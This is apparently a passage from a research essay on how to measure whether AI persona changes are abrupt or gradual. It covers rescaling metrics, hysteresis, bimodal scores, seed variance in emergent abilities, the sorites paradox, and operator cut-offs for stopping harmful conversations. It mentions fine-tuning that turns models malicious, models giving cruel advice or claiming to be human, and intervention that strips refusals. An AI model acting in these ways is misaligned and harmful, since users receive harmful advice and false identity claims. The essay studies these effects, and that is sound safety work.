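All four columns describe the same five measurements. The log-odds change by the same amount with each doubling of the number of examples. Per example, the log-odds change fastest at the start, while the probability changes fastest between two and four examples.

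The same trick works on any continuous curve that keeps rising. If we relabel each value of the outcome with the dose at which the model reached it, the curve becomes a straight line. Other relabellings put nearly the whole rise in a short stretch of the dose range. The steepness of such a curve therefore depends on the scale we use to measure the outcome.

Steepness can still matter when the purpose of the measurement determines both scales. If an attacker has to write every example by hand, and each persona-matching answer does the same amount of harm, then probability per example is the right unit. A rise of 19 percentage points per example then measures how much the risk grows with each example the attacker writes.

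### What rescaling cannot remove

Converting probabilities to log-odds, or the number of examples to its logarithm, is a continuous rescaling. It can change the size of the differences between values, but it keeps different values distinct and in the same order. A cut-off is not such a rescaling because it gives many different scores the same label.

A true discontinuity remains after any such rescaling. If the trait score jumps from 20 to 70 at some dose, changing the units can make the jump look smaller, but neither new units nor tests at more closely spaced doses will produce the missing intermediate scores.

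An empty gap between two groups of replies does not depend on the metric either. If every reply at a given dose scores either below 20 or above 70, relabelling the scores will not put a reply in the middle. Small samples always contain some gaps by chance, so the gap has to stay empty as the researcher collects more replies. Some judges use only a few of the available scores, which can also create a gap. A second judge, or a measure that needs no judge, can help rule this out.

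Hysteresis means that the outcome at a given dose depends on whether the model reached that dose from below or from above. This sign also does not depend on the metric, because two different outcomes at one dose remain different on any scale. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, mention a report of hysteresis in a small network that first memorised sums and later learned the general rule.

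Hysteresis requires something that carries over from one dose to the next. A network with fixed weights keeps nothing between separate runs, so hysteresis cannot occur if the researcher starts a new conversation at each steering strength. Within one conversation, the earlier text stays in the prompt, so a researcher could test for hysteresis by raising the strength over ten turns, lowering it over the next ten and comparing the replies at equal strengths. In fine-tuning, the weights retain the effects of earlier training, which is why Rao and colleagues trained their model back and forth.

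Gradual change can also produce hysteresis, so hysteresis does not by itself show that anything jumped. Suppose the nth example in a prompt moves the log-odds by 0.5/√n, upwards if it matches the persona and downwards if it matches the default. Ten persona examples followed by ten default ones leave the log-odds about 1.2 above where they started, and the reverse order leaves them about 1.2 below. The order matters only because earlier examples have larger effects, and no single example moves the log-odds by more than 0.5.

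Switching metrics can change more than rescaling one does, because two metrics may rank the same replies differently. When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness, its rated forgiveness rose in some games while its decisions became less forgiving. A gap in trait scores may therefore be absent from activations or from choices, so a researcher has to check each.

### Jumps that an average hides

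Averages can cause the opposite error and make an abrupt difference look gradual. Suppose every reply scores either 5 or 95 for a trait, and the share of 95s is 10, 50 and 90 per cent at three doses. The mean scores are 14, 50 and 86, though no reply scores between 5 and 95. A model whose replies all shifted together could produce the same three means.

Applying two cut-offs to the stored scores separates these cases. In the table, the scores of the second model's replies have a standard deviation of 5.

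| Mean score | Only 5s and 95s: share above 20 | Only 5s and 95s: share above 80 | Shared shift: share above 20 | Shared shift: share above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 10% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 86 | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 88% |

If the responses are a mixture of two kinds with a gap between their scores, any cut-off within the gap gives the same result. If all the responses shift together, the cut-off determines when the trait seems to appear. A yes-or-no verdict is therefore a fair summary of the mixture but a misleading one of the shift, and the reverse is true of the mean.

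Whether the mixture counts as an abrupt change depends on whether we look at individual replies or at the proportion of each kind. The replies come in two distinct kinds, but the proportion of each changes gradually with the dose. The shares of speaker identities may also change gradually under steering.

The gap can also be between prompts or between separately trained models, rather than between replies to one prompt. Finding out which requires sampling several replies per prompt, several prompts per model, and several separately trained models.

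### Two peaks from a single group

Seeing two peaks in a histogram is weaker evidence than finding an empty gap, because a change of scale can create peaks. Suppose that a model's log-odds of a persona-matching answer vary across prompts in a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². This is one group with a single peak. When we convert the log-odds to probabilities, the peaks and troughs of the new distribution lie at the values of p that satisfy

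log(p/(1−p)) = σ²(2p − 1).

One solution is always p = 0.5. At that point, the left side has a slope of 4 and the right side has a slope of 2σ². If σ² is greater than 2, the right side is steeper, and the two sides are also equal at one point below 0.5 and one above. The distribution then has peaks at those two points and a trough at 0.5.

With a standard deviation of 3, about 23 per cent of the prompts have probabilities below 0.1 and another 23 per cent have probabilities above 0.9. Only about 5 per cent fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The histogram looks like two separate groups, but a larger sample would keep adding prompts to the middle. With just 50 prompts, there is a 6 per cent chance that none would fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

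Changing the scale can also hide the gap between two groups. If half of the prompts have log-odds near −7 and the other half near −4, their probabilities are about 0.1 and 1.8 per cent, and the two groups look like one on a plot from 0 to 100 per cent.

Scores with a single peak can still come from two groups. When two bell curves of equal size and equal standard deviation are added together, the sum has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Conditions for Bimodality and Multimodality of a Mixture of Two Unimodal Densities* (Došlá, 2009) derives similar conditions for many other distributions. A judge's noisy scores could therefore blur two distinct characters into one broad peak.

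### A tipping point in capabilities

In the dispute about emergent abilities, two replies to Schaeffer and colleagues rely on continuous scores. For the first, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 sets of tasks against each model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting the next token), not against model size.

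On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. Those four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two sets of maths word problems, one in each language.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point stayed near 2.2. The Brier score improved somewhat before that, but they argue that this was not real progress. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress. They suspect that the smooth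 Brier curves of Schaeffer and colleagues also consisted mostly of scores worse than those from giving every option equal probability, with only the largest model doing better.

They make a similar objection to an earlier finding that the probability of correct answers rises smoothly. The probability of incorrect answers can also rise during training, so a continuous score may be smooth because it measures something other than the ability in question. The same could happen with personas if a researcher tracked only the probability of a persona-matching Yes, which may rise because the model has become more willing to answer in one word. Log-odds avoid this particular problem by comparing the two answers.

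Du and colleagues found a bend rather than a jump, because performance stays flat until the loss falls below 2.2 and then climbs gradually. Rescaling the metric cannot remove the flat stretch, since a constant stays constant in any units, but a suitable rescaling can smooth out the bend. The model may still be changing during the flat stretch, as the average probability could stay at 25 per cent while the model improved on some questions and got worse on others.

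The persona equivalent would be a trait whose log-odds stay flat up to some dose and then begin to rise. The evil scores that Park and colleagues recorded early in fine-tuning resemble this, but a score near the bottom of its scale has little room to register early change. Measuring the log-probabilities of a fixed set of evil replies at every step would show whether the trait really stays flat at first.

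### Training runs that fall into two groups

The other reply, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, provides evidence of actual gaps. It compares many copies of the same model that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Each model size had 200 copies, and at many sizes they split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

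The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain network size. The average accuracy and the share of copies with an accuracy above 20 per cent rose more smoothly as the networks grew. A researcher who trained one copy at each size could have found either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed.

The researchers then replaced exact match with a continuous error, the largest loss on any single token of an answer, averaged over the test problems, and the copies still fell into two groups. The split appeared suddenly, once the networks had three layers or, in the experiment on width, two attention heads (parallel units within a layer). Most copies still failed at those sizes, so the minimum size for learning the skill was well below the size at which a typical copy learned it.

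They found a similar split in a pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each training mixture, they made 80 copies of the model, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies scored near zero and others 25 per cent or more. When it made up more than 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or higher. The copies' losses on MMLU also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Some clusters, especially among the weakest models, were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy.

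The number of peaks depends on the scale, so this test alone would not prove that there are two kinds of model. The evidence is stronger because the split appears in both accuracy and loss, while the loss on the training data has a single smooth peak. But part of the split comes from format, because the copies near zero had failed to give valid multiple-choice answers at all. The split is therefore weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems. Du and colleagues would instead attribute the late rise on MMLU to difficulty, since a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

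An experiment on grammar most resembles a choice between personas. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. New sentences showed which rule a model had learned. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most six-layer models followed the second rule every time, while some never did. Most three-layer models followed it around 70 per cent of the time, so they applied neither rule consistently.

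A researcher could run a persona version of these experiments by fine-tuning 80 copies of a model on the same share of bad advice, with different seeds, and measuring the log-odds of malicious answers in each. If there were a gap between the malicious and harmless copies, it would remain under any rescaling. The copies might differ less than the models in these experiments did, because fine-tuning normally starts from the same trained weights.

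If there were such a gap, a study that trained only one copy at each share of bad advice would be hard to interpret. Suppose 20, 50 and 80 per cent of copies turn malicious at three successive shares. A researcher who trains one copy at each share has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a single switch from harmless to malicious. That switch is equally likely to fall in either interval, so its position would not be evidence of a threshold in the data.

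Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is. In his view, an emergent ability belongs to the network as a whole and does not reduce to the behaviour of its parts. This may be true of personas, but it does not show whether they appear abruptly, because a property of the whole network can also develop gradually.

### One example at a time

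Even complete data on the probabilities would leave it unclear when the word "persona" applies. In the invented model, the log-odds of a persona-matching answer are √N − 6 after N examples. The model answers as the Assistant with no examples and gives the persona's answer 98 per cent of the time with 100. No single example changes the probability by more than about 2 percentage points, so it seems that one more example can never turn the Assistant into another persona. But if that is true at every step, the model is still the Assistant after 100 examples. By the same reasoning, if we start with 100 examples and remove them one at a time, the model is still the other persona when none are left.

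Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. It usually starts from the claim that adding one grain of wheat cannot turn something that is not a heap into a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The series of prompts meets these conditions if the model, the questions and the order of the examples stay fixed.

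Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts three replies among the most popular. One is the epistemic theory, which holds that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. On this view, one example in the series, say the 32nd, ends the Assistant persona. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, holds that the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary through a relationship too complex to discover. Measuring the model more precisely would not help, because we could know the log-odds exactly and still not know where the word stops applying. The theory keeps ordinary logic intact, but it is especially hard to believe for a technical term that few people have used for long.

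In degree theories, a sentence can be partly true. "The model is the Assistant" might be completely true with no examples, half true with 36 and almost completely false with 100. Each step of the argument is then slightly less than completely true, and the small shortfalls add up.

The probability of an Assistant-like answer can differ from the degree of truth. A model with a probability of 0.5 might give answers that are all half in character, or it might alternate between two complete characters. The encyclopedia mentions another difficulty, that we sometimes cannot say which of two patches is redder because they differ in both hue and brightness. Similarly, a reply in which the model admits to being an AI but gives cruel advice is not clearly more or less Assistant-like than a kind reply in which it calls itself Alex Carter.

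The third reply, supervaluationism, says that there is no fact of the matter in the borderline zone. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* argues that a borderline sentence is neither true nor false, because some acceptable ways of making the vague word precise would make the sentence true and others would make it false. Suppose the acceptable ways of making "Assistant" precise put the boundary at different points between 25 and 49 examples. Then the model is definitely the Assistant with 10 examples and definitely not with 64, and with 36 the question has no answer. It is still true that some example is the last one to leave the Assistant in place, because that holds wherever we draw the line, but it is not true of any particular example.

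The borderline zone also needs boundaries, and these seem no sharper than the original one. Lu and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem when they sorted replies into full, partial and absent role-playing. A middle label gives unclear cases a place, but it requires two boundaries instead of one.

Some cases are unclear only when judged by a particular method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes these from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle. If a judge cannot tell which character wrote a short reply, a longer conversation or the token probabilities may settle the question, but more data will not help if the model is still halfway between two characters after every relevant measurement has been made.

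In one version of the paradox, a speaker classifies the cases in order. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that once speakers switch to the other label, they become inclined to apply it to several cases they have just passed. A judge that rated replies in order of dose might do the same, which would produce hysteresis in the ratings even if the model had none. Scoring each reply separately, or in random order, avoids this.

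### Smooth curves and sharp boundaries

Two personas can have a boundary between them even if the measured curve is smooth. The share of replies in each character can change gradually while every reply clearly belongs to one or the other. Even if the replies do pass through intermediate forms, the personas at the two ends may be as different as a few grains and a heap. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, notes that philosophers often use sorites arguments to show that a word has borderline cases. The series of prompts shows that "Assistant" has borderline cases, but not that it lacks clear ones.

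A steep curve does not prove that a boundary exists, either. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the curve for a yes-or-no answer steeper without changing anything in the network. A steep change may also affect only one trait, whereas a persona is a recurring pattern of many traits. For example, Gilg and colleagues made the Assistant comply with many harmful requests without making it sound more evil, so an abrupt loss of refusals would not by itself show that another character had taken over.

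Several traits changing together would be better evidence for a boundary. Suppose that at some dose, half of 100 replies claim a human identity and half give cruel advice. If the two traits are independent, about 25 replies will show both, 25 neither and 50 just one. If there are two personas, one with both traits and one with neither, about 50 replies will show both and 50 neither. The test works best when the intervention targets only one of the traits, because a prompt that asks for a cruel human would itself link them.

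This kind of boundary is a scarcity of intermediate combinations, so it can exist whichever theory of vagueness is correct. The theories matter more when intermediate replies are common and we still want to say where one persona ends.

### Cut-offs chosen for a purpose

An operator may need a cutoff even where the model has no boundary. Suppose the operator must decide whether to stop a conversation before the next answer, which will be harmful with probability p. If allowing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, stopping is worthwhile when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. If stopping unnecessarily is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 0.9.

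If persona-matching answers are treated as the harmful ones, these limits fall at about 14 and 67 examples in the invented model. The crossover point, at 36, is the right cut-off only if the two errors are equally bad. The two operators agree about the model but weigh the errors differently, and both of their cut-offs are legitimate.

Supervaluationists can treat such a cut-off as one acceptable way to make a vague word precise. Epistemicists can accept it as a rule for action that need not match the word's hidden boundary. Delia Graff Fara defended a version of the epistemic theory in which the boundary shifts with the speaker's interests, which brings the two even closer together.

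Nghiem and colleagues use a 6 per cent cut-off to call a checkpoint dangerous, and a team could reasonably use it to decide when to stop training. But the team could not infer that the model's character had changed at that step, or that a second model, judged by a different cut-off, had changed later than the first.
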